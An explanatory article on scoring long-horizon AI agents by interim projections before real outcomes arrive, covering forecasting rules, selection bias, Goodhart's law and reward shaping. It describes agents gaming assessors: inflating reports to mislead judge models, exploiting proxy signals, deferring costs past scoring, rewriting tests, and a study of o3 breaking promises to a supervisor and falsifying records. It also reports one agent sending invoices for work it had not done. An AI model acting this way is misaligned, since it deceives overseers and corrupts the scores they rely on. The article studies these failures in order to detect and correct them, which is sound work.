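# Scoring long-horizon AI agents on interim projections before real outcomes arrive

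## What it means to score an agent on a projection

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with software around it, that pursues a goal by taking many actions in a row, such as searching, writing code, sending messages and spending money. Evaluators score agents to compare them, and trainers score them to improve them. For a small coding task, a test that runs in seconds can provide the score. For other tasks, the real result arrives only after weeks, months or years, so people who need a score sooner have to use an estimate of that result.

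Suppose a company gives an agent $20,000 and the job of launching a new bicycle lamp. The agent sets the price, writes the shop page, buys advertising and answers customers. The company cares about the profit after twelve months, but it wants to score the agent after one. On day 30, an analyst looks at the orders so far and estimates a twelve-month profit of $40,000. Eleven months later, the accounts show a profit of $25,000.

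The $25,000 is the *realized outcome*, what actually happened by the date that matters. The analyst's $40,000 is a *projection*, an estimate of the realized outcome made before it is known. The analyst is the *assessor*, a role that a model, a simulator or a market can also fill. *Resolution* is when the realized outcome becomes known, here the end of month twelve. The *projection gap* is the projection minus the realized outcome, here $15,000, and a positive gap means that the projection overstated the agent's result. If the company meant to replace the day-30 score later, that score was *provisional*, and *settlement* is the correction at resolution that removes the $15,000 the agent would otherwise keep as credit.

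Researchers usually call such work "long-horizon", though they tend to mean something narrower. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. A launch can take few actions and still involve a long wait. The agent might take its last action on day 30, eleven months before the profit comes in. A long coding task may take hundreds of actions, but the final test can run as soon as the agent stops.

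An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions, in practice a trained model. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions from high-reward attempts more likely. A *value estimate* is a prediction, from the current state, of the reward still to come. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to divide credit among an agent's actions, writes it as V(s) = E[R | s], the expected final reward R given the state s. If the reward is the year's profit, the analyst's $40,000 is a value estimate for the state of the launch on day 30. The estimate assumes a particular policy from then on, so the same order book would be worth less if a worse agent took over customer service on day 31.

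### Scoring the forecast itself

An assessor can also state a probability, such as a 70% chance that the lamp makes a profit within the year. A scoring rule turns that probability and the eventual outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

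The most common example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The analyst's 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the lamp makes a profit and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. An analyst who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Retreating to 50% also worsens it to 0.25, because 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

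All of this grades the analyst once the real outcome is known. The agent's score is the projection itself, which it receives on day 30, so it benefits from a higher projection whether or not that projection is accurate. A proper scoring rule gives the analyst a reason to be honest without changing the agent's incentives.

The two roles coincide when forecasting is the agent's whole job. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to give probabilities for events in the news. Its reward came from scoring those probabilities against real outcomes, not projections, with a proper scoring rule (a logarithmic one). On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. But the events were only days or weeks ahead of each forecast, and all of them had resolved before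 training began. A company launching a new lamp has no past launches of that lamp to train on.

### Why a good forecast does not drift

An analyst who expects to raise a forecast next week should raise it today. The reason for the increase is already in hand. Stated as a rule, today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's:

p(today) = E[ p(tomorrow) | what the forecaster knows today ]

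Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The forecast can still change sharply, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction from what the forecaster already knew.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. After the first toss it moves to 50% or 0% with equal probability, so the average is still 25%. They also derive how much a forecast should move: the expected sum of its squared changes, up to when the outcome is known, must equal p(1 − p), where p is the opening forecast. For the coins that is 3/16. The sum is 5/16 for each of the two sequences that begin with heads and 1/16 for each of the two that begin with tails, which averages to 3/16.

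Real forecasters deviate modestly from this standard. In Augenblick and Rabin's data, over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events moved their probabilities about 20% more than the uncertainty they resolved. Once the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as the uncertainty they resolved. The movement test works well for probabilities because they have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as profit, an evaluator also has to know the spread of possible results before calling the swings excessive. A projection that swings from $10,000 to $90,000 and back may be rational if profits could run into the millions. The rule against predictable drift still applies to profit.

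Language models can drift too. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability a model expressed as it reasoned through a question, and regressed the change in that probability on its starting value. For a rational forecaster, whose beliefs have the martingale property, the slope is zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so the higher a model started, the further up it tended to go. On forecasting questions, the set-ups with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but an evaluator can run the same regression, without outcomes, on any model used as an assessor. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to the successive answers a model generates, and notes that the model's beliefs converge to a limit where the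 property holds.

The company with the lamp can use this to check the analyst before month twelve. If, over fifty launches, day-30 projections have fallen by a fifth on average by month six, the right day-30 figure for the lamp was nearer $32,000. Passing the check proves much less than failing it. In a market where 30% of launches make a profit, an analyst could give every launch a 30% chance of profit, and those projections would never drift, but they wouldn't help the company distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

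### Ranking, training and deciding whom to continue

A projected score can serve three purposes, which require different levels of accuracy. The first is to rank agents in a benchmark. A ranking can be right even when the scores are far off, since an analyst who overestimates every launch by $15,000 leaves the order unchanged. But the order can be wrong when the error differs between agents, for instance because one writes more impressive reports.

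A company may instead use projections to decide which of its running agents to continue. Errors then matter more, because the highest projection tends to be one that is too high. If ten launches are equally good and an analyst's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000, the highest projection will be too high by about $15,000 on average. The damage is limited because there are only ten launches and the company can reassess them next month.

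Errors in the projection matter most in training, which compares thousands of attempts. With ten thousand attempts in the same example, the highest projection would be about $38,500 too high. Training also changes the policy, so later attempts build on whatever raised the projection before. If a cheerful weekly summary adds $5,000 to the analyst's projection, a benchmark records the effect once, but training teaches the agent to keep writing cheerful summaries. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in chat assistants. The effects of advice on someone's life appear days or weeks after the conversation, so training uses engagement or perceived helpfulness instead, and optimization "gravitates toward whatever signal is dense and available".

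### Why evaluators do not simply wait

Waiting a year would remove the projection gap, but one obstacle is that the model may be gone by then. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives August 5, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4.1, a model dated August 5, 2025. Had that model started the lamp launch on its first day, the profit figure would have arrived on the day it was retired. When Anthropic deprecated Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026, barely a year after that model's date, five newer Opus models were already active. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, lasts slightly longer and shuts down on December 11, 2026. A twelve-month result therefore mostly measures a model that nobody is choosing any more, though it is still useful for judging the assessor, whose old projection can now be compared with the accounts.

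An agent also learns little per attempt from a late reward. Agents in current training take from ten to over a hundred turns, and Zhang describes the effect of giving them a single reward at the end. One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task and gives every token in the attempt the same credit. A wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound actions after it therefore get the same penalty. By Zhang's rough calculation, with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. The lamp's profit is an even worse signal because it combines the effects of the price the agent set on day 3, the advertisement it bought on day 20, and a competitor's discount in month seven that had nothing to do with the agent.

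Real-world trials are also expensive. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they used about $2,800 of model time, spent $360 on real transactions and earned nothing, so each attempt cost about $450. At that rate, ten thousand attempts would cost $4.5 million. They would also burden strangers. One agent sent out $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the lab had to void them.

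Even real profit is only an early measurement if the trial is much shorter than the period of interest. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and compete on actual profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen businesses, each with $1,000 of starting capital, lost money in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent can rank high over three days by spending little, but that may not be a good way to run a business for a year.

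By 2026, developers commonly scored an agent's work along the way. Chen and colleagues find that as tasks get longer, a single final result becomes less informative, so researchers build step-by-step signals for both training and evaluation. Their survey counts 167 papers on training for long tasks, 62% of them posted in 2026. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and credits each turn with the change in progress. It had the highest completion rate at three model sizes on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. *TRACE* (2026) adds credit at each tool call but keeps the check on the final answer as an anchor, partly because the scores of a trained process reward model (a model that scores each intermediate step) may drift away from correctness.

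Both methods have a final check within the training run, which the lamp launch lacks. Zhang treats learned value estimates, process reward models and model judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against a suitable test, such as the result of continuing the work from the point being scored. For a launch, that calibration takes months. Chen and colleagues also raise a hypothesis they call "correlated measurement bias". If the training and evaluation signals rest on the same ideas of what progress looks like, checking one against the other will partly miss a mistake in those ideas. No experiment in their corpus tests this hypothesis.

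### Five kinds of projection

The company could get its day-30 number for the lamp in any of five ways:

- A value estimate comes from a model that has learned from earlier attempts to predict the final reward from the present state.
- Judged progress is the opinion of a person or a model who reads what the agent has done and rates how well the launch is going.
- A simulated outcome is the profit at the end of a year that a simulator plays out in minutes, with artificial customers and competitors.
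- A market price is what traders will pay on day 30 for a contract whose payout depends on the profit at month twelve.
- An early measurement is a real quantity that is available now, such as first-month sales or the share of buyers who come back, which past launches have linked to profit after a year.

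## How an agent can gain from the gap between projection and outcome

The lamp agent's score is the analyst's projection, so an overestimate counts as much as real profit. The agent can benefit from such errors in four ways. It can launch the plan with the highest projection, which is usually one the analyst has overrated (*selection*). Its own reports can raise the analyst's expectations (*persuasion*). It can produce signs of a good launch, such as repeat orders, without affecting what normally causes them (*acting on the signs*). It can also arrange for benefits to arrive before the scoring and costs after it (*timing*).

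### Selection

Suppose the agent drafts 100 plans for the launch and the analyst projects the profit of each. We measure profit in units of $10,000 above or below an average plan. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. Each projection is a true value plus an error, so the projections have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

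The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan has a projection of about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the projections, so on average half of a high projection, here about 1.77, is true value and the other half is error. The company expects the plan to earn $35,500 more than an average plan, but it earns about $17,700 more.

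Neither the analyst nor the agent cheated: the analyst's errors average zero over the 100 plans, and the agent sensibly launched the most promising one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that decision-makers who choose this way should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect is largest when the options are nearly equal. In a correction to their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment with three equally good options at 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. Training often resembles the case with equally good options, because one policy makes many similar attempts at the same task.

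An agent can gain more by drafting more plans. With 10,000 plans, the selected plan would have a projection of about 5.45 and a true value of about 2.72. The extra search would find a better plan, but the unearned credit, which is the gap between projection and true value, would also grow from 1.77 to 2.72.

An outcome audit can reveal this. The company launches a few randomly picked plans alongside the winners, then compares each plan's projection with its outcome. If the random plans match their projections on average and the winners fall short, selection explains the gap. If the random plans also fall short, the analyst is too optimistic about plans in general. The audit's weakness is that results take a year to arrive, and by then a retrained agent may be drafting different plans that the analyst misjudges in different ways.

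### Shrinking the estimate

The company can also correct the projection without waiting. If it knows how widely true values and errors vary, it can calculate the expected true value V of a plan with projection P:

E[V | P] = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error))

Both variances are 1 in the example, so the company should halve every projection. The winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is right on average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is the kind of Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the same remedy ("just use Bayes!") for selection error, which it describes as the easiest part of the wider problem to beat.

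Shrinkage can improve the company's choice of product as well as its forecast. If the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar products and 2 for novel ones, the company should multiply projections by 0.8 for familiar products and by 0.2 for novel ones. A familiar lamp projected at 2 is then worth 1.6 on average, twice as much as a novel gadget projected at 4.

This works in practice for a fixed set of options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to randomized product experiments at Meta, where teams launch the changes that tested best and then find the gains smaller than estimated. The method reduced the bias more than existing ones did. The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss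 from having picked the wrong option. In the lamp example, the truly best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51 on average, which makes the regret about 0.74. Halving every projection doesn't reduce that regret.

The formula fails once the agent can change the error. Suppose the agent picks up a habit, such as quoting enthusiastic customers, that adds 2 to every plan's projection without changing its value. The winner's projection is now 5.55, and halving it gives 2.77 for a plan still worth 1.77. Halving also leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. If the same effort could raise a plan's true value by 1 or its error by 2, the halved score rises by 0.5 for the real improvement and by 1 for the error, so training still favors the error. A lucky error on one attempt has little effect on what the agent learns because it doesn't recur, but a repeatable one, like the cheerful weekly summaries, becomes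 part of the policy even if the agent has no intention to deceive anyone.

A second analyst could correct the projection for the winning plan, bringing it to an average of 1.77, if the two analysts' errors were unrelated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how this can fail when both analysts are statistical models. The paper simulates a real problem, matching refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in a setting where no matching rule can beat random assignment. The standard method fits a model to past placements, uses it to choose new ones, and then uses model predictions to estimate the improvement. In the simulation, this method produced estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugee programs, made in the same general way, range from 22% to 75%.

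Bastani and colleagues also prove that the problem remains even if the data are split, with one model used to make a choice and another to evaluate it. Two models of the same type can share biases, for instance because both pull their predictions toward zero where data are thin. If an optimizer exploits those biases in the first model, the second will repeat the error instead of revealing it. Corrections like Meta's avoid this problem because they compare a few options, each applied to everyone, and a simple average gives an unbiased estimate of each option's effect. An agent that adapts its actions to every situation is much closer to the refugee case.

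### Persuasion

When an analyst reads the agent's weekly reports, the score partly reflects how the agent describes its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much difference an agent's description can make. The researchers recorded 800 attempts by AI agents at web tasks such as booking and shopping. They then rewrote the agents' written reasoning, left every action and screenshot unchanged, and asked nine AI models to judge whether the attempts had succeeded. In one attempt, the agent needed a hot spring package starting on March 30 but clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked this as a failure, but marked it as a success after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to claim that the agent had picked the right date.

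Invented progress of this sort misled the judges most. For two of them, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, it raised the share of failed attempts that passed as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. Changes in style alone, such as a more confident tone, added 5 to 10 points. In a separate test on 50 tasks, the researchers told one agent to report problems plainly and another to play them down. The two agents succeeded at almost the same rate, but two judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points.

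The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers wrote or requested the misleading accounts, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents produce them unprompted. But these judges had screenshots that showed whether the task was done. An analyst on day 30 has no such evidence about month twelve, so there is less to contradict an optimistic report. Human raters have the same difficulty with a chatbot's promises, which a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) addresses.

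The company can check how much the agent's reports influence the projection by giving a second analyst the orders and bank statements but not the reports, and comparing the two projections. A large difference means that the reports matter, though some of it may come from real information, such as a deal with a bicycle chain that starts in the autumn. Withholding the reports can therefore remove useful information. When the judges in *Gaming the Judge* could no longer read the agents' reasoning, most of them recognized fewer of the real successes, and o4-mini's rate fell by about 13 points. A milder remedy, warning the judges not to trust the reasoning, cut the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18.

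An agent can also influence a blind analyst. The lamp agent writes the shop page and the emails to customers, which the analyst may still see. If the company trains the agent on the blind analyst's projections, any persuasion that reaches the analyst this way will earn reward.

### Acting on the signs

Past launches may show that products with many repeat buyers in the first month go on to earn high profits, because people who like a product buy it again and recommend it. An agent can also get repeat buyers by sending every customer a half-price voucher for a second lamp. The vouchers raise repeat orders, and with them the analyst's projection, without making customers like the lamp any more. Drug trials have the same problem when a treatment improves a laboratory measurement without helping patients live longer.

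*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model, which learns to predict how good an answer is, may score longer answers higher. Choosing the answers it scores highest will then produce longer answers that are no better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models learn to produce such features in training because doing so is easier than producing better work.

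Measurements that the agent can neither edit nor inflate would help. The company can prevent editing by counting repeat orders from the payment processor's records instead of the agent's own dashboard. This matters because Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the ways agents get higher rewards. But the voucher orders are real payments, so the payment processor will count them. To keep the voucher from raising the score, the company needs a measurement that the agent can improve only by making the launch better. An independent survey asking random buyers whether they would recommend the lamp comes closer to this.

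Even the survey is a reliable check only while it stays out of the reward. If it counts toward the reward, training will strengthen whatever improves survey results, which might include putting a free gift in the box. This can happen even if nobody tells the agent that the survey exists. The company could use the survey only to check the projection. But if it keeps discarding agents with poor survey results, it is again selecting, to some extent, for whatever improves those results.

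### Timing

Suppose the agent offers free returns for ninety days. It sells 300 extra lamps in the first month, and customers return 200 of them in months two and three. The order book on day 30 includes all 300 sales, so the projection is too high unless the analyst allows for the returns. Unpaid refunds inflate the balance of a simulated shop in the same way.

Studies of coding agents provide the best measurements of harm that appears after an agent's work is scored. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. They had agents carry out the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. The task, agent and tests were the same both times, so the difference in results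 measures how much harder the agent's earlier work made its later changes.

Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the later task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code rather than the developers'. The difference grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When everything from the earlier changes also had to keep working, the success rate fell from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6% on the agents' own. Benchmarks that start every task from the developers' code, such as the widely used SWE-bench, don't measure these declines.

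However, a thorough test at the time of the first change would have caught most of the problems the agent later had building on its own code. In about two thirds of cases, that code was already failing tests of the earlier changes before the later task began. Where it passed them all, the agent did as well on its own code as on the developers' (a difference of +2.7 points, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This is encouraging for early scoring, but three changes, typically of a few dozen lines or fewer, are too few to show problems that build up over years.

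For the lamp, the company can score the agents again on day 120 to see whether any early leaders have fallen behind. But an agent that expects a score on day 120 can gain by offering 150 days of free returns, and each extension adds back some of the wait that the projection was meant to avoid. The company can instead subtract expected returns and repairs from the day-30 score, but this misses any cost that nobody thought to list.

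### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With projected scores, the regularity is the past relationship between projections and real outcomes, and rewarding or selecting agents by their projections puts pressure on it.

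*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds. Regressional Goodhart is the selection error worked out above. The voucher is a case of causal Goodhart, where an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, and it covers deliberate persuasion and deliberate postponement of costs. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds, and it can make any of the four routes worse. For example, an analyst who has only seen launches with 10 to 100 reviews in the first month has little basis for judging one with 5,000.

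How much harm the pressure does depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. In the example of the 100 plans, the errors were normal, so very large ones were rare and more search kept finding better plans. Suppose instead that the analyst mistakenly adds 10 to the projection for one plan chosen at random. That plan will almost always win, but its average value is 0, the same as that of any plan picked at random. An agent in training makes thousands of attempts, so it has many chances to find a mistake like this and then keep exploiting it.

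A gap alone doesn't identify its cause. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that the four kinds of Goodhart failure are "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and that each needs evidence of its own mechanism. Any of the four routes could have caused the lamp's $15,000 gap, as could an unforeseeable discount by a competitor.

### Do trained models aim at the score?

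An agent can take any of the four routes without trying to get a high score. Training may leave it with habits, such as writing cheerful reports, that happened to raise its score. But an agent could also learn to work out what its assessor rewards and do that, which would make it harder to correct. If the company replaced the analyst with one who ignored cheerful reports, an agent with only the habit would keep writing them for a while, whereas an agent aiming at the score would look for whatever impressed the new analyst.

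The two are hard to tell apart by watching them, because a model that pursues the grade and a model that pursues its developers' wishes act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what the model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing code and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in behavior:

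grader gap = rate of behavior f when the grader favors f and leadership opposes it − rate of f when leadership favors f and the grader opposes it

The two parties must want different things. In early trials that gave only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties agreed with it, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. They trained the beliefs into the models because a model that reads an odd grading rule in its instructions may suspect a test.

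They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, leadership or a fictional EU law about harmless matters of coding style, on average across 14 sets of tasks. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some of the other tasks, including the more realistic programming exercises.

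The most striking results came from the test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the main effect was that believing honesty would be rewarded lowered the rate. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed the same pattern.

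The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tests the method on models whose aims were known in advance. Three models, each trained to please either the grader, the user or the leadership, mostly showed the expected preference, although the user-pleasing one leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the first had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

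The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, and o3 is now an old model. A large grader gap also doesn't establish a model's ultimate goal. The model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. For long projects, the main limitation is that Højmark and colleagues mostly used short, simple programming tasks. They also found that models recalled the planted beliefs less reliably in more complex settings, so a small gap on a long task could mean that the model had forgotten the belief. They did not test an agent whose grader was forecasting a result months away.

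## Value estimates used as rewards

Value estimates are the easiest of the five kinds of projection to produce in bulk, because a trained model can compute one after every action. Suppose the company replaces its analyst with a model trained on records of earlier launches. For simplicity, let the realized outcome Y be 1 if the lamp makes a profit within the year and 0 if it doesn't. The value estimate V(s) is then the model's estimate of the probability of a profit, given the state s of the launch.

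### Learning from a later estimate

The obvious way to train such a model is to wait for each launch to finish and then move all its earlier estimates toward the result. *Temporal-difference learning* moves each estimate toward the next estimate instead:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, say day 30, s′ is the next state, day 60, and r is the reward received between them, which is zero for the lamp until the accounts close. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and γ = 1 means no discount. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which events since s have changed the estimate.

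Suppose that on day 30 the model estimates a 0.60 chance that the lamp will make a profit, and that on day 60, after many customer returns, it estimates 0.40. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the day-30 estimate becomes 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.40 − 0.60) = 0.58. The next launch that looks like this one on day 30 will get the lower estimate, ten months before anyone knows whether the first launch made money. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, compares this to driving home. A driver who expected a 30-minute trip but is stuck in traffic after 25 minutes, with another 25 to go, can tell before getting home that 30 was too optimistic.

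Training on a later estimate can even work better than training on the real outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a player who reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game. It leads to a position that the player knows from long experience loses 90% of the time, but this game ends in a lucky win. Training on the outcome would credit the unfamiliar position with a win, whereas temporal-difference learning gives it the low value of the position that followed, which is based on many games. Similarly, if a competitor's bankruptcy rescues a failing launch in month seven, the launch's early decisions shouldn't get the credit.

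If a model is accurate, its temporal-difference errors average zero, meaning its forecasts don't drift up or down on average. Inaccurate estimates can also pass this test. The last step connects the estimates to real results, because there the algorithm sets the value of the finished state to zero and uses the real outcome as the reward. The company can therefore learn from a launch before it finishes, but only if other launches have finished. Recursive forecasting, in which forecasters predict their own later forecasts, also needs a real outcome at the last step.

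### Why the highest estimate is too high

Many reinforcement learning methods also use value estimates to choose actions. Q-learning, one of the oldest, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It updates that estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. When the estimates are noisy, the maximum tends to pick an overestimate, which is the same selection effect. The update then copies the overestimate into the estimate for the previous state, and later updates carry it further back.

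*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) showed how large this overestimation can be in simulated roulette. A player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a common step-size schedule, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. With a schedule that reduced the step size more slowly, they were still above $9.50. An agent that acted on either set of estimates would keep betting. The discount factor of 0.95 helps explain the size of the estimates, because errors accumulate across updates. If taking the maximum makes each target $1 too high, the error grows until it reaches 1/(1 − 0.95) = $20.

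Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. Set A picks the action a\* that looks best in the next state, and set B supplies its value:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γQ_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a)]

If the samples are independent and unbiased, B's estimate of a\* is right on average, because the luck that made a\* look good in A's data is absent from B's. But if a\* is sometimes not the best action, this double estimator underestimates the best action's value on average. In roulette, it approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation.

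The company could copy this by training two models on separate halves of its past launches, then using one to choose a plan and the other to score it. That would remove errors due to chance, but not biases the two models share, as in the refugee simulation.

### Paying the estimate or paying the change in it

Once the company has a model that produces V, it must decide how to turn V into a reward. The simplest scheme gives the agent the current V as its reward after every action. Suppose V is 0.30 when the lamp sells at full price and 0.50 during a sale, because past launches did well during sales. The agent can start a sale, end it, and start it again, receiving a reward after each action.

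| Action | New estimate | Pay if the reward is the estimate | Pay if the reward is the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the sale | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| End the sale | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| One full round | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Ten full rounds | 0.30 | 8.00 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, an agent that improved the launch in three steps, to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, would earn 2.10, about a quarter of what the other agent earns for ten pointless rounds. An agent could even skip the loop and collect 0.30 a step by doing nothing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts or delay the end of a task.

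If the company rewards an agent for increases in the value estimate and subtracts reward for decreases, the agent gains nothing by repeatedly lowering and raising the estimate. In an early experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a goal without penalizing it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For every move from s to s′, add this bonus to the ordinary reward:

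F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever policies were best before the bonus are still best after it, even if Φ is a poor guide to the real value of a state. The reason is that the bonuses cancel. With γ = 1 and Φ = V, the total over T steps is

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

The sum telescopes, meaning that every estimate between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. With discounting, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task continues indefinitely and the potentials stay bounded, γ^T shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so can't change their ranking. For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the potential of every final state must be zero.

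Conversely, any other bonus that depends only on the move can change which policy is best, unless one knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still have nonzero bonuses. With γ = 0.9, the bonus for starting the sale is 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.15, and the bonus for ending it is 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.23. Positive bonuses on single steps do not give any loop a net gain.

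The guarantee covers which policies are best but doesn't cover how quickly training finds them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by leading the agent away from the useful parts of the task.

*Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential is updated along with the policy. An extension of the theorem allows changing potentials, as long as each shaping reward subtracts the same figure that the previous one added. Suppose the model rates the lamp at 0.60 on day 30, and the company then retrains it. The retrained model would have rated the day-30 state at 0.50, and it rates the day-60 state at 0.55. The correct shaping reward is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. If the company recomputes the old figure and uses 0.55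 − 0.50 = +0.05, the agent receives an extra 0.10 that nothing in the launch justifies.

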